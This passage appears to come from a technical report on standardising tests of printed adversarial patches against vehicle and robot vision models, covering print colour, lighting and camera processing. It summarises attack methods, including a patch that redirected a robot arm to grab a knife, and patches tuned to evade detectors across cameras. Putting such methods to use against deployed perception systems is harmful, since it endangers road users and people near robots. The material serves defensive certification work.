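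Hue had the largest effect. Three palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and chroma as the measured one, but randomly chosen hues, scored 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136 (the net rates are 0.001 lower). The standard deviation of these scores was three times that between seeds. The match was approximate, because converting the palettes to displayable colours left their mean chroma between 27.5 and 32.8, and each palette had only one run. Even so, seed variation does not easily explain the difference between the lowest and highest scores. Two printers with gamuts of the same size and strength could therefore produce attacks of very different quality, and nobody yet knows why some sets of hues work better than others.

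It is unclear how much of this applies to road vehicles. The images are aerial views from a simulator, and the models were trained on either the same simulated city or general photographs. The team also photographed printed decals on toy cars, but these few photographs were not enough to determine whether the simulated rates hold outside the simulator. The palette tests used only one model.

The median of 14.4 includes the scanner's error as well as the printer's. Ashraf (2018) points out that a camera's red, green and blue values depend on the light source and the camera's own response as well as on the object's reflectance, and the same holds for a scanner. A spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light wavelength by wavelength, would largely remove the scanner's error. The drop in chroma is probably too large for the scanner alone to have caused.

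### Simulating colour drift

The palette tests optimised a new pattern for every set of colours. A certification laboratory has the opposite problem, a fixed pattern whose colours drift. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, simulated this with patches on 1,000 photographs and an image classifier, changing each colour value at random by up to a set percentage. One patch could use the full range of brightness and two had to stay pale:

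| Colour drift | Full brightness range | Range limited to 0.35 | Range limited to 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.5% | 74.2% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 68.6% |
| 15% | 85.9% | 77.6% | 43.2% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 27.3% |

The first two patches start with nearly the same success rate, but at 20 per cent colour drift one has lost 6 percentage points and the other 22. The palest patch has lost 47. Shao concludes that patches tolerate slight colour variation in printing, which is fair for 10 per cent drift. On a standard screen scale, darkening a mid-grey by 10 per cent produces a colour difference (ΔE00) of about 5, and darkening it by 20 per cent produces about 10. The typical error on the decal study's printer was larger than both.

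Random drift is also a poor model of printing errors. A printer that dulls a particular green dulls it everywhere it appears, whereas random errors partly cancel when the camera blends neighbouring points. Shao's other colour test added the same amount to every value in the patch and changed the success rate by less than 2 percentage points. Real printing errors fall between these cases because each colour shifts consistently, but different colours shift differently.

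*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tests how colour changes affect an attack. Its patterns consist of flat patches in a few fixed colours, and the optimiser moves only the boundaries between patches, so the colours can be changed while the shapes stay the same. In digital images of clothed people, patterns in one woodland palette cut a detector's average precision from 0.60 to 0.29. Repainting the patterns in a different palette removed nearly all of their effect. Lightening a single dark green almost to lime raised average precision by about 0.17, which undid roughly half of the attack's effect. No working printer makes an error that large, but the direction of an error also matters, since shifting another green towards cyan made the attack stronger.

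### Learned colour corrections

Some attackers predict the colour change and design their patterns to allow for it. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a study of attacks on robots, printed a reference chart, photographed it with the robot's own camera, and fitted a third-order polynomial from requested to photographed colours. The optimiser then evaluated every candidate pattern using its predicted colours. A full third-order polynomial has 20 terms for each output channel, so the chart needs at least 20 well-spread colours and preferably many more.

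In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network as the colour model. Their printed patch was meant to make a robot arm pick up a knife when the user had asked for a carrot. It disturbed at least one step of the robot's reasoning in 13 of 15 trials and controlled the whole movement in 5. The method also used a perspective correction and expectation over transformation, so these rates do not isolate the colour model's contribution.

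Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, trained two image-generating networks to imitate the whole process of printing and scanning, including blur and ink spread. One needs digital and scanned images aligned pixel by pixel, while the other can learn from unmatched sets. Adding the simulators to expectation over transformation raised the attack success rate against a licence-plate detector and against a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. That classifier is a concern for test laboratories because it shows that printers leave traces distinctive enough for a network to tell them apart, and a colour chart records only some of these traces.

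A correction learned through a camera is useful to an attacker but causes problems for a laboratory. It combines the effects of the printer, lamp and camera in one function, so the laboratory has to refit it whenever the lamp changes. It also works best with the camera that photographed the chart, which may favour one vehicle under test over another. A laboratory should measure the print on its own and treat the camera separately.

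### Paper, vinyl and sign sheeting

Paper is cheap and suits indoor pilot trials, but it curls and absorbs moisture. Many white papers also contain brighteners that turn ultraviolet light into visible blue, so their color can match a reference under one lamp but not under another.

Vinyl suits stickers and decals. The laboratory has to let solvent inks dry fully before adding a protective laminate. It then has to measure the colours again, because the laminate changes colour and gloss. Vinyl can also stretch during installation, which thins the ink and distorts the pattern.

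Road signs use retroreflective sheeting, which contains glass beads or small prisms that send light back towards its source, so a sign lit by headlights looks bright to a camera in the same vehicle. An ordinary vinyl sticker on the sign stays comparatively dark, and a white area that matches the sign by day can look nearly black at night. Transparent ink printed directly on the sheeting behaves differently because light passes through it on the way in and again on the way out. A paper poster covering the whole face removes the retroreflection. The control for a poster should therefore be the normal sign design, without the adversarial pattern, printed on the same paper. Otherwise, the effect of the paper will be attributed to the pattern.

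Two standards cover the sheeting, EN 12899-1 for fixed road signs in Europe and ASTM D4956 for retroreflective sheeting in the United States. Both set permitted regions for daytime colour and minimum values for the coefficient of retroreflection, which relates the light returned towards the source to the light arriving. ASTM D4956 requires new white sheeting to reach at least 70 candelas per lux per square metre for Type I and 580 for Type XI, measured at an observation angle of 0.2 degrees and an entrance angle of −4 degrees.

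These standards ensure that drivers can see and recognise a sign, but they are far too loose to define a test artefact. Of two compliant signs, one can return several times as much light as the other, and their reds can differ visibly. A test report should name the sheeting's manufacturer, product, type and lot, and give the laboratory's own measurements.

### A print specification

ISO 13655 specifies how to measure the colour of prints. The instrument lights the surface at 45 degrees and measures straight down, or the reverse, which excludes most glare. The standard defines four measurement conditions. M0 leaves the ultraviolet content of the light loosely defined, M1 matches it to the standard daylight D50, M2 removes the ultraviolet, and M3 also uses polarising filters to suppress surface reflections. On paper with brighteners, M1 and M2 can give clearly different colours for the same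 patch, so a ΔE00 value is incomplete without its measurement condition. M1 is the sensible default for artefacts that will be photographed in daylight.

A workable specification has seven parts:

1. Fix the digital file. Two laboratories that each optimise their own pattern add seed variation, which moved the printable decal's success rate on SegFormer-B0 between 0.127 and 0.172 with the same settings.
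2. Name the printer, inks, material, laminate, profile, rendering intent and driver settings, and forbid automatic colour enhancement.
3. Print a full chart when setting up the printer, and a short strip beside every artefact. The strip should contain each main colour of the pattern, several greys and the solid inks.
4. Measure the strip with a spectrophotometer under M1, after drying and lamination, on a stated backing. Record gloss separately, because the 45-degree geometry largely ignores it.
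5. Keep one approved print in the dark as the master, and set the tolerance between each copy and that master. A tolerance against the digital file would be pointless for colours outside the gamut, which miss their target on every print.
6. Print the control artefact in the same batch. Record the date, ink and material lots, strip readings and every rejected copy.
7. Measure the strip before and after each test session, and replace the artefact when it leaves the tolerance, reaches its maximum age or shows damage.

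A reasonable starting tolerance is a median ΔE00 of at most 1.5 from the master, with no main colour above 3. A well-maintained inkjet printer should be able to meet it. Different instruments give different readings for the same colour, so laboratories should exchange one physical strip and compare their readings of it before they compare artefacts.

The details differ by material. The age limits below are cautious starting points for a laboratory that has no fading data of its own:

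| | Paper | Vinyl | Retroreflective sheeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable use | Indoor pilot trials | Stickers and decals, daylight tests | Complete signs, any test with headlights |
| Colour measurement | ISO 13655, M1 | ISO 13655, M1, after lamination | Daylight colour under D65, as the sign standards require, at several rotations |
| Additional measurement | Gloss, flatness | Gloss, printed dimensions after mounting | Coefficient of retroreflection for each main colour |
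| Maximum age in use | One week indoors, one day outdoors | Three months outdoors | One year outdoors |

Sheeting needs its own measurement procedure because its prisms reflect light differently as the sheet turns. The sign standards also calculate daytime colour for D65, a bluer daylight than the D50 used in ISO 13655, so a laboratory has to recalculate a D50 result from the measured spectrum before checking it against the sign standards' limits.

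### Whether a colour tolerance can guarantee an attack rate

A tolerance on ΔE00 limits how different two prints look to a person. To limit the difference in attack success as well, the laboratory would have to know how much each permitted error changes the model's output.

Let g be the model's score for the wrong label minus its score for the right one, so that the attack succeeds in a frame when g is above zero. Suppose that no colour error within the tolerance can change g by more than c. Only frames in which g lies between −c and c can then change from success to failure or back, which gives

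|ASR(copy) − ASR(master)| ≤ share of frames with |g| ≤ c

In the borderline frame from Eykholt and colleagues described earlier, the margin g was 0.06 (0.37 minus 0.31). If c is also 0.06 and 12 frames in 100 have margins that narrow, two acceptable copies could differ by up to 12 percentage points. If every frame had a wide margin, the same tolerance would make no difference.

The bound is valid, but a laboratory cannot get c from a colour measurement, because c depends on the model, the pattern and the direction of the error. The gap between Shao's patches and the cyan shift in the Voronoi patterns illustrates this. A laboratory with access to the model can estimate c by recolouring the digital pattern within the tolerance and looking for the worst case, although the search may miss it. If a finished vehicle shows only a sign on its dashboard, the laboratory cannot observe g at all.

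Keeping printed colours within a tolerance cannot guarantee that the attack's success rate will also stay within one. A colour check is still useful because print errors are easy to detect, and it can rule out bad printing as the reason a vehicle passed. To check the attack itself, the laboratory has to test each new batch alongside the master on a reference camera and model, and reject any batch whose success rate differs from the master's by more than the master's own rate varies between runs.

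## Lighting

A print that matches its master can still look different on camera, because the image depends on the light as well as the ink. Test reports often describe the light with a single lux figure. A lux meter measures light at one point while facing one direction, averages it over time, and weights each wavelength by the human eye's sensitivity to it. Two set-ups with the same reading can therefore differ in spectrum, direction, evenness, glare and flicker, any of which can change the image the model receives.

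### From illuminance to luminance

The camera responds to luminance, which for a matt surface follows directly from the illuminance. A matt surface has the same luminance L from every direction. To find all the light leaving one square metre, add up the light over the hemisphere in front of it, allowing for the fact that a surface seen at an angle θ looks narrower by cos θ:

M = ∫ L · cos θ · 2π sin θ dθ (from θ = 0 to π/2) = πL

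The surface returns a fixed share of the light it receives, its reflectance ρ, so M also equals ρE, where E is the illuminance. Therefore

L = ρE / π

Suppose a white ink reflects 80 per cent of the light and a dark ink 5 per cent. The last column adds glare of 100 candelas per square metre to both inks, roughly what a glossy laminate produces when it reflects 4 per cent of the light from a lamp panel with a luminance of 2,500 candelas per square metre.

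| Illuminance | White ink | Dark ink | Ratio | Ratio with veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lux (bright office) | 127 cd/m² | 8 cd/m² | 16 : 1 | 2.1 : 1 |
| 25,000 lux (daylight) | 6,366 cd/m² | 398 cd/m² | 16 : 1 | 13 : 1 |

Without glare, the brightness ratio between the white and dark inks is the same in daylight as in the office, so a camera that adjusts its exposure could record almost the same picture in both. A camera with a fixed exposure would record very different pictures, because the dark ink in daylight is three times as bright as the white ink in the office.

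The veil adds the same amount of light to every colour, so it brightens dark colours proportionally more. At 500 lux it makes the white ink about 1.8 times as bright and the dark ink more than 13 times as bright. It also makes strong colours look pale. Outdoors, the veil brightens with the daylight because the laminate reflects the sky. An overcast sky with a luminance of 8,000 candelas per square metre would add about 320 candelas per square metre and reduce the daylight ratio to about 9:1.

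A laboratory can measure the veil by pointing a luminance meter at a white and a dark patch from the camera's position. If the readings are L_w and L_d and the reflectances ρ_w and ρ_d, then

veil = (ρ_w · L_d − ρ_d · L_w) / (ρ_w − ρ_d)

In the office example with glare, the readings would be 227 and 108, and the formula returns the assumed glare value of 100. A lux meter on the sign would read 500 lux with or without the glare.

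### Direction and evenness

The reading also depends on which way the meter faces. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and its beam delivers 60,000 lux to a surface facing it squarely, the beam delivers 30,000 lux to the road and 52,000 lux to a vertical sign facing the sun's compass direction. A sign facing the opposite way receives no direct sunlight and depends on skylight. A meter lying flat on the road gives the same reading for both signs.

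Indoors, lamps close to the sign light it unevenly. With one small lamp 1.5 metres from the centre of a 75-centimetre sign, 45 degrees to one side, the near edge receives 2.8 times as much light as the far edge. With the lamp at 5 metres, the near edge still receives 37 per cent more. Adding a matching lamp at the same distance on the other side reduces the difference between edge and centre to about 1 per cent.

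### Spectrum and metamerism

Two inks are metameric if they match under one light and differ under another. In a simplified example, a red channel responds equally to light at 600 and 640 nanometres. Ink A reflects 50 per cent at both wavelengths, while ink B reflects 20 per cent at 600 and 80 per cent at 640. Daylight that supplies one unit of light at each wavelength gives both inks a signal of 1.0. Many white LEDs emit little deep red. An LED that supplies 1.5 units at 600 and 0.5 at 640 still gives ink A a signal of 1.0, but gives ink B only 0.7.

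Two laboratories with different ink sets could both meet a colour tolerance measured under standard daylight (D50) and still photograph different colours under their LEDs. Stating the colour temperature does not solve this, because a "5,000 K" LED and daylight of the same colour temperature have different spectra. The laboratories can use one ink set throughout, or each can recalculate the colour difference ΔE00 from the measured reflectance spectra and the spectrum of its own lamp.

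Camera colour filters differ from the eye's response, so inks that look the same to a person in daylight may not match on camera in the same light. Some cameras also respond to near-infrared light, which many dark inks reflect strongly and a lux meter does not measure.

### Flicker

Many dimmable LEDs control their brightness by switching on and off rapidly, so camera images can differ even when the lux reading is the same. If a lamp pulses 200 times a second and stays on for 1 millisecond each time, an exposure of 1 millisecond can capture all, part or none of a pulse, whereas an exposure of 10 milliseconds always captures the light of two pulses.

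Some mains-powered lamps flicker at 100 hertz in Europe and 120 hertz in North America. Most cameras read the rows of a picture one after another, so this flicker produces dark bands across the picture. At 30 frames a second, a lamp in North America flickers four times per frame, so the bands stay in place and may cover the same part of the sign throughout the test. In Europe it flickers three and a third times per frame, and the bands move. Laboratories in the two regions could therefore get different results with the same lamp design, camera and print.

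### Brightness in the Schack study

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, varied the light on a fixed indoor scene and tried to reproduce each change digitally. The scene held a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They tested two patches printed on ordinary paper. The "global" patch targeted the detector YOLOv3 and was meant to suppress detections wherever it appeared in the picture. The "local" patch targeted YOLOv5 and had to overlap the object it was hiding.

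The team varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux and fixed the camera's exposure time, so that brighter light could overexpose the picture. They ran most tests with one webcam and repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second, to check that the results were not specific to one camera.

Dimmer light made little difference to the global patch. In brighter light, the patch stopped working once parts of the picture clipped, meaning they reached the highest value the camera can record. Mean average precision (average precision averaged over object types) then returned to its level without a patch. The digital copy of the patch worked equally well at every brightness, so an attack optimised only against digital brightness changes could seem robust to light but fail in an overexposed picture.

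The local patch behaved differently from object to object. These are the detector's average confidence scores with the patch in place, so a lower score means a stronger attack:

| Room light | Person | Bottle | Plant | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lux | 0.541 | 0.258 | 0.498 | 0 |
| 15 lux | 0.162 | 0 | 0.523 | 0.377 |
| 35 lux | 0.043 | 0 | 0.528 | 0.700 |
| 61 lux | 0.009 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.710 |
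| No patch, normal light | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.814 | 0.915 |

When the light increased from 6 to 61 lux, the attack on the person went from weak to nearly perfect, while the attack on the racket did the reverse. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patch clipped less because it had no bright spots of reflected light, but they say the differences between objects need further tests. The racket's score of zero at 6 lux is also hard to interpret, because a detector might miss a racket in near-darkness even without a patch, and the scores without a patch are for normal light only. Testing a control artefact at every light level would have shown whether the patch caused the zero.

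Scores also varied at a constant light level. At 15 lux, the person's score had a mean of 0.162 and a standard deviation of 0.167, which suggests that detection was intermittent. Lamp flicker is one possible cause, since consumer lamps often pulse when dimmed, but small movements of the patch or camera noise could also cause the variation.

### Coloured light and its digital imitation

For the colour tests, the team lit the scene with an IKEA RGB lamp and set its hue in the companion app. With the global patch under coloured light, YOLOv3 achieved a mean average precision of 0.4, compared with 0.14 in a digital imitation of the same lighting. The imitation therefore made the attack look much stronger than it was. The team reported a discrepancy of about 64 per cent.

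The gap is real for that pair of pictures, but part of it comes from imperfect imitation of the lit scene. The imitation used a small neural network, trained on 23 of the 28 pictures, to find the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation changes that best matched the scene. The network's mean squared error was 0.53. If this was calculated on standardised pixel values, as the method suggests, about half of the variation between pictures remained unexplained. Applying one set of adjustments to the whole picture also cannot reproduce metamerism, in which two inks with the same pixel values can change differently under the lamp.

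In tests across the full range of hues, the physical patch failed between about 200 and 300 degrees, from blue to magenta. Changing the hue digitally caused only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees.

The results for the local patch show that an app setting is a poor description of the light. When the hue setting went from 42 to 43 degrees, the bottle's score fell from 0.348 to zero and the person's from 0.600 to 0.314. A one-degree change in hue is unlikely to have caused this. The two settings probably also differed in saturation or brightness, since the team acknowledge that the lamp changes these along with hue. Another laboratory with a different lamp could enter the same setting and produce a different light.

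### What the lux figures leave uncertain

The team rescaled the sensor readings from 4–61 lux to about 68–243 because the readings did not match the brightness it had calculated from the pictures. This reduced the ratio of the brightest to the dimmest value from about 15 to 3.6, which a change of units could not do. Ordinary image encoding, which compresses bright values, would reduce a ratio of 15 to about 3.5, so the rescaled figures look more like pixel values on the usual scale of 0 to 255 than illuminance in lux.

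The exposure setting is also unclear. The paper gives the baseline as 15 nits (candelas per square metre). By the formula above, white paper that reflects 80 per cent of the light needs 59 lux to reach that luminance. That is almost the top of the range, yet the pictures clipped within the range. The team may have meant 15 lux, one of the levels in their results. A laboratory repeating the test would have to guess between two light levels that differ by a factor of about four.

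Despite these problems, the study still supports the finding that clipping can defeat a printed patch, because that result depends on the exposure and not on the exact illuminance. But the problems prevent anyone from using the study to set a light level for certification. The study covers one indoor scene and one printing process, and its brightest setting is about a sixteenth of the minimum light level for UN braking tests.

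### Later work on light

More recent studies vary the light but seldom measure it in enough detail to separate its effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) uses photographs of 30 printed patches taken under five light intensities, at 3, 6 and 9 metres and over a wide range of angles. The patches fooled the detector under different lighting conditions, but the paper numbers the intensities from 1 to 5, so another laboratory cannot reproduce them. The 540 frames provide only 18 per patch, or about one for each combination of light intensity and distance, without accounting for the different angles.

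Woo and Lee reprint outdoor results for patches on cars filmed from above in sun and shade. In a car park, the proportion of the detector's score that remained with the patch applied was 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. Both the vehicle and the lighting changed, so these figures cannot show how much of the difference came from the light. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* acknowledges a similar problem, because the lighting could not be kept fully equal between recordings with and without the patch.

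Coloured light can also be part of the attack. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a patch whose effect depends on a coloured flashlight. Its success rate fell almost to zero in strong sunlight, as expected, because a flashlight that adds 500 lux supplies half of the light on a sign in a 500-lux room but only 2 per cent at 25,000 lux.

Bagley and colleagues showed patches on a screen instead of printing them, and placed the screen beside cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. This makes many patches easy to compare, but a screen emits its own light. At 300 candelas per square metre, it would be more than twice as bright as white paper under 500 lux, and dimming the room would darken the figure but not the patch. Researchers can use such tests to rank patterns, but not to measure how a printed sign responds to a change in light.

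### Light in current braking tests

Tests of automatic emergency braking already specify ambient light. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires natural light above 1,000 lux for car targets and above 2,000 lux for pedestrian targets. The light must be homogeneous over the test area, and the vehicle should not drive towards or away from a low sun. The amended European Union text of 2024, as published in Spanish in the official gazette BOE, keeps these figures and adds 2,000 lux for bicycle targets. It also says the vehicle need not reach the required speed reductions when there is extreme glare on the sensors, such as blinding direct sunlight.

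The paragraph on test lighting sets no upper limit on illuminance, gives no figure for "homogeneous" and does not specify which way the meter should face. Direct sun can deliver 100,000 lux, so illuminance in two valid tests may differ by a factor of 50 or more. This range is reasonable for a braking test, which needs only enough light for the vehicle to detect a large target. It is too wide for an attack test, because a patch may work at one end of the range and fail at the other.

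The American standard, FMVSS 127, also covers pedestrian braking in darkness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted it through *Final Rule Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Light Vehicles*. NHTSA answered petitions against the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Volkswagen had argued that the darkness tests may require infrared cameras. If manufacturers fit them, a limit in lux will give little information about the light those cameras use. The Alliance, an industry group, had asked for a more specific definition of "visibility" in the test conditions, but NHTSA declined to provide one.

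Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, specifies artificial light in more detail. Its *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) is the closest model for an attack test. It describes an urban night test that refers to the European road-lighting standard EN 13201, and covers the tilt and orientation of the lamps, a measurement grid, the measuring tools and the records to keep. According to the software company MathWorks, four groups of pedestrian scenarios in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) run both by day and by night, while most others run by day only. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds glare to the conditions for checking a manufacturer's claimed performance.

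The UN rules may also come to cover pedestrian braking at night. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) records a German proposal for the UN working party to take up the subject.

### A lighting specification

An attack test can keep the UN minimums and the exclusion of low sun, but it also needs upper limits and a description of the light on the sign itself. The values below are starting points for a first comparison between laboratories:

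| | Indoor | Outdoor, daylight | Night, headlamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Lamps close to the standard daylight D65, measured spectrum on file | Sun and sky, with spectrum, cloud and sun angles recorded | The vehicle's own headlamps, beam setting locked |
| Light on the sign | 500, 2,000 and 10,000 lux | One stated band, such as 10,000–20,000 lux | Measured at each test distance; at most 0.1 lux with headlamps off |
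| Measuring points | Nine across the face, meter facing outwards | Centre and four edges, meter facing outwards | Centre and four edges, meter facing the vehicle |
| Evenness | Each point within 5% of the mean | Each point within 10%, no shadow edges | Reported, with no fixed limit |
| Drift | At most 2% in a session | At most 10% in a drive | At most 5% between checks |
| White-to-dark ratio | At least 70% of the value without glare | At least 50% | Measured and reported |

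The 70 per cent limit permits faint reflections of grey walls in a laminate. The earlier office example would fail, because the lamp panel cut the ratio to 13 per cent of its glare-free value.

The laboratory should measure the spectrum of its lamps from 380 to 780 nm in 5 nm steps, extending to 1,000 nm if the camera responds to infrared. ISO 23603 grades daylight lamps by how well metameric pairs still match under them, which is more informative than colour temperature. The laboratory should also recalculate the colour difference between each copy and the master for its own lamps and apply the print specification's tolerance. Repeating the tests under an ordinary white LED would show whether the attack depends on the spectrum.

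**Warm-up and drift.** LEDs lose output and change colour as they heat up. The operator should run them at the test level for at least 30 minutes, and start testing only when readings taken five minutes apart agree within 1 per cent. The operator then repeats the check every hour and at the end of the session. If a check fails, the laboratory discards every result since the last check that passed.

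A fast light sensor connected to an oscilloscope shows flicker that a lux meter averages out. If the lamps run on a steady direct-current supply, their light output should stay within 2 per cent of its mean. The laboratory should repeat the check at every dimmer setting, because some lamps that are steady at full power flicker when dimmed.

Broken cloud can change outdoor light severalfold within a minute. A logging light meter beside the sign, facing the same way, lets the laboratory reject any drive during which the light left the specified band. The control artefact needs to be tested in the same band and at the same sun angles as the attack artefact, otherwise the net rate will include the effect of different lighting.

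**Headlamps.** Cars switch their automatic headlamps on at different light levels, so the operator should set the beam by hand and disable any function that dims it around signs. The report should include the lamps' height, aim and distance from the camera. A headlamp that sends 2,000 candelas towards a sign 50 metres away would light it at 2,000/50², or 0.8 lux. White Type I sheeting at its minimum coefficient of 70 would then return 56 candelas per square metre, compared with about 0.2 for matt white vinyl.

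That coefficient applies at an observation angle of 0.2 degrees. At 50 metres from the sign, the angle is about 0.8 degrees for a camera 0.7 metres from the headlamp and about 1.7 degrees for a camera 1.5 metres from it, where the sheeting usually returns much less light. The same sticker on the same sign has a different contrast for a low car and a tall van, even with identical headlamps. Testers have to treat this difference as part of the vehicle under test, and record the sign's luminance from the camera's position so that other laboratories can check it.

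## The camera and the capture procedure

Two cameras placed side by side can produce different images of the same sign in the same light. Every stage between the lens and the model can weaken, strengthen or recolour a printed pattern, and these stages differ between cameras.

### What each stage does to a printed pattern

The lens and sensor determine how much detail the image records. An object of width W at distance Z covers about f·W/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has an f of about 1,660. At 30 metres, a 75-centimetre sign covers 42 pixels and a 2-centimetre element of a sticker covers 1.1. At 10 metres, they cover 125 and 3.3. If the lens spreads each point of light over two pixels, the small element is lost at 30 metres but still visible at 10. Halving the field of view roughly doubles the pixel counts, so a test at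 30 metres differs from one camera to another. *AdvScene* (2026) lists this projected scale, the camera's path and the target's pose among the factors that determine a fixed patch's effect once it is in place.

Most sensors have a mosaic of colour filters, so each pixel records only red, green or blue, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This estimation can give fine coloured detail false colours. Some automotive sensors replace the green filters with clear ones to gather more light, which changes how they distinguish one ink from another.

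Noise matters most in dim light. If a pixel collects 10,000 electrons, the count fluctuates by about 100, or 1 per cent, but if it collects only 100, the count fluctuates by about 10, or 10 per cent. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) smooths out the noise and may also remove faint parts of the pattern.

Automatic exposure sets how long the sensor gathers light and how much the signal is amplified. Too much light clips the bright inks, as in the Schack tests, and too long an exposure smears them. Suppose the same camera travels at 30 miles an hour past a sign 3 metres to the side of its path. When the sign is 15 metres ahead, its image moves at about 300 pixels a second, so a 20-millisecond exposure smears it over 6 pixels and a 2-millisecond exposure smears it over less than 1.

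Many automotive cameras merge several exposures into one high-dynamic-range image, then compress its brightness range to fit the model's input. If the camera takes the exposures one after another, a moving sign can appear with a double edge. If the compression adapts to each part of the image, the same sticker's contrast depends on its background.

White balance scales each colour channel to remove the tint of the light. One simple method assumes that every scene averages to grey. If a reddish poster raises the average red value to 0.24 while green stays at 0.20, the camera multiplies all red values by 0.83, including the poster's. The correction grows as the car approaches and the poster fills more of the frame.

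Sharpening exaggerates edges, including those of the pattern. Compression discards fine detail, starting with colour detail. A phone or dash camera nearly always compresses its recordings, but a car's perception model may receive uncompressed frames, so a recording may differ from the model's input.

### Attacks tuned to one image signal processor

Suppose an attack relies on neighbouring pixels that are alternately 5 levels too bright and 5 too dark. An ISP that sharpens will enlarge the difference, and one that averages neighbouring pixels will erase it. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, turned this into a deliberate attack on one camera. They minimised

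L(f(x + δ), t) + Σᵢ λᵢ · L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

where x is the raw image, δ the change to it, t the wanted label, f the targeted ISP followed by the classifier, fᵢ the same classifier behind each other ISP, and L the prediction error. The first term pushes the targeted camera towards the wrong label, and the second penalises any change in what the others predict.

Two of the four image signal processors (ISPs) were commercial chips that the team could not compute gradients through, so they trained a neural network to imitate each one. The output of a general imitation looked right but often led to poor attacks, so they had to retrain the network on altered versions of the images they meant to attack.

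They first ran the attack without the second term, on 1,000 images. The diagonal of this table counts only the intended label, and the other cells count any misclassification:

| Attack made for | Run on Myriad 2 | Run on Mali C71 | Run on bilateral filter | Run on demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 (chip) | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| ARM Mali C71 (chip) | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
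| Bilateral filter (software) | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only (software) | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

Even with the more lenient count, an attack made for one chip misled the classifier behind the other only about a third of the time. Transfer also depended on direction. Attacks made for the bilateral filter, which smooths the picture, nearly always worked without it, while attacks made without the filter worked with it in 40 per cent of cases. A pattern that survives heavy processing will probably survive light processing too.

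With the second term added, success on the targeted chips stayed at 92 to 94 per cent and transfer between them fell below 5 per cent. The team then kept one chip and changed the lens. Success on the targeted lens was about 90 per cent, with less than 10 per cent transfer.

In the ISP tests, the team added faint changes to raw data after capture, and in the lens tests they displayed the altered image on a monitor, so no test used a printed attack. A bold sticker should survive processing better than a faint perturbation. The study shows that the ISP alone can determine whether an attack works, but not how often this happens with stickers on signs.

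### Patches meant to work on any camera

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to design a printed patch that hides a person from a detector whichever camera takes the picture. They trained a network to imitate a camera's image signal processor (ISP), with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. They then alternated between improving the patch and searching for the ISP settings that weakened it most. The simulation left out exposure time, aperture and sensor gain.

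The team photographed each patch 20 times with each of six cameras, five pictures in each of four sessions:

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| New patch, no ISP simulation | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
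| New patch, random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
| New patch, worst-case ISP settings | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

The full method is clearly better than the others. Varying the ISP at random did not improve results on average, so the benefit came from searching for the worst case.

The differences between cameras could be partly due to chance. If all six had a true rate of 70 per cent, 20 independent pictures from each would give a spread as wide as the third row's about one time in three. For AdvPatch, the oldest patch, the corresponding chance is roughly one in ten. Pictures from the same session are also unlikely to be independent, which weakens the evidence. The paper illustrates the camera's influence with an example in which the patch without ISP simulation fails on the Redmi, where the detector finds the person with a confidence of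 0.92, but succeeds on the iPhone. Over all 20 pictures, however, the same patch did better on the Redmi.

In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, ISP processing usually made attacks more successful, although they state that it inherently weakens them. They ran eight patches through four ISP settings, and the success rate was higher than without the ISP in 31 of the 32 combinations. AdvPatch's rate rose from 19.7 to as much as 38.3 per cent. Part of this increase is a general loss of detection, since the random-noise control rose from 7.3 to 14.9 per cent under the same setting, but AdvPatch's rate still nearly doubled after subtracting the control.

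JPEG compression, tested as a defence on the physical photographs, also raised the attack's success rate from 70.0 to 90.8 per cent for the patch without ISP simulation. For the full method, the rate fell slightly, from 95.8 to 93.3 per cent. In the digital tests, compression hardly affected the detection of people without patches. Two laboratories using the same print and camera could therefore report rates 20 points apart if they saved their frames in different file formats.

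Simulating the ISP has since become an accepted part of attack design. *ISPCloak* (2026) mentions ProjAttacker, a projector-based attack that also simulates the ISP. A test report should state which ISP settings the simulation covered, as well as the range of simulated views.

### Three cameras and an unchanged scene

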